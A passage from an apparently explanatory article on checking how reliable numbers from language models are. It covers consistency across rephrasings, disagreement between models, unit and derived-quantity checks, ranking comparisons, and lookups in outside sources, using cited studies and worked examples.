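| Wrong, with one number throughout | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Average CV, if varied answers have a CV of 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Large models A and B have the same average CV, but A gets 75 rivers right and B only 50. When the CV is 0, 12% of A's numbers are wrong, compared with 41% of B's.

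Model A fits the pattern Tan and colleagues found, in which inconsistent errors fall and self-consistent ones stay level. A CV of 0 is therefore slightly more reliable in Model A than in the small model, where 17% of numbers with a CV of 0 are wrong. But a high CV becomes less useful as a warning as the model improves, since it catches only 15 of Model A's 25 errors, compared with 40 of the small model's 50.

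Some real comparisons look more like model B. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA (89% against 82% of answers agreed), but its most common answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). In a follow-up with 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of three Claude models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right more often (63% against 58%). That gap is two or three questions and could be chance.

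In Althoubi's results, by contrast, the 32-billion-parameter model's wrong answers matched each other less often than the 8-billion-parameter model's on all five benchmarks with reasoning off. But the two models got different problems wrong, so this doesn't show that size makes wrong answers less consistent. The lower CVs of the larger models in Lehmann and colleagues' study are therefore ambiguous on their own. A fair comparison would also include the share of each model's low-CV numbers that are wrong.

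### Asking a second model

Two models that have learned different wrong numbers will disagree. If one gives a river's length as 600 km three times and the other gives 800 km three times, each has a CV of 0, but the six answers together have a CV of 0.14.

Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely shared self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between models to measure uncertainty. They found that two answers from each of five models separated right answers from wrong ones better than ten answers from one model. Disagreement between models was most useful when the original model's answers hardly varied, which is when the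 CV fails.

The benefit of checking with a second model depends on how often it repeats the first one's errors. Suppose 1000 numbers have a CV of 0 and 100 of them are wrong. The second model confirms 720 of the 900 right numbers. If it also repeats 10 of the wrong ones, only 1.4% of the confirmed numbers are wrong. If it repeats 60, 7.7% are wrong, which is not much better than the original 10%.

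*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. The 9.6% figure also counts questions that the second model got right, so the two results are compatible. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so checking against a second model may become less effective as models improve.

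Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Disagreement between two models doesn't by itself show which is right.

### Asking the same model something else

Asking a different question about the same fact may change an answer that stays the same across paraphrases. The checks in this group are based more on reasoning than on experiments.

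The simplest check is to change the unit. A model that gives 1000 km in every wording should give about 621 miles when asked for miles. If it gives 750 miles, at least one of the figures is wrong. Matching figures don't confirm the answer, because the model may have converted a wrong number. A gap of a few per cent is no cause for concern, since rounding can produce it. For example, 621 miles rounded to 600 is equivalent to 966 km.

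A derived quantity is harder to produce by conversion alone. If a model gives a country 10 million people and an area of 100,000 km², its population density should be 100 people per km². An answer of 140 would show that at least one of the three figures is wrong, but not which. The figures could also agree and still be wrong, either because they came from the same outdated source or because a reasoning model calculated the density from the wrong population.

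Ranking questions test the number against known values. If a model puts an 800 km river at 600 km but also ranks it as longer than a river known to be 700 km long, the two answers conflict. A comparison can expose the error only if the known river's length lies between the model's number and the true one, so the researcher needs several comparisons. A conflict is also weak evidence against the number, because models' rankings often conflict with numbers that are correct. The order of the names also affects the answer. Lehmann and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to choose correctly when the larger item was in the position the model chose more often, so each pair should appear in both orders.

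### Consulting an outside source

Checking the number against an outside source is the only way to compare it with something other than a model's output. Like an answer key, the source must match the question's scope and can itself be wrong. If the model learned its figure from a widely copied page, finding that page again does not independently confirm the figure. An official survey or census is better than a second website that may have copied the first.

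Looking up a random sample of the low-CV answers is enough to estimate how often such answers are wrong. If 10 out of 100 are wrong, the error rate among all low-CV answers is probably between 5% and 18%. The sample should include both famous and obscure entities, with a separate error rate for each group, because a combined rate could hide a much higher one among the obscure entities.
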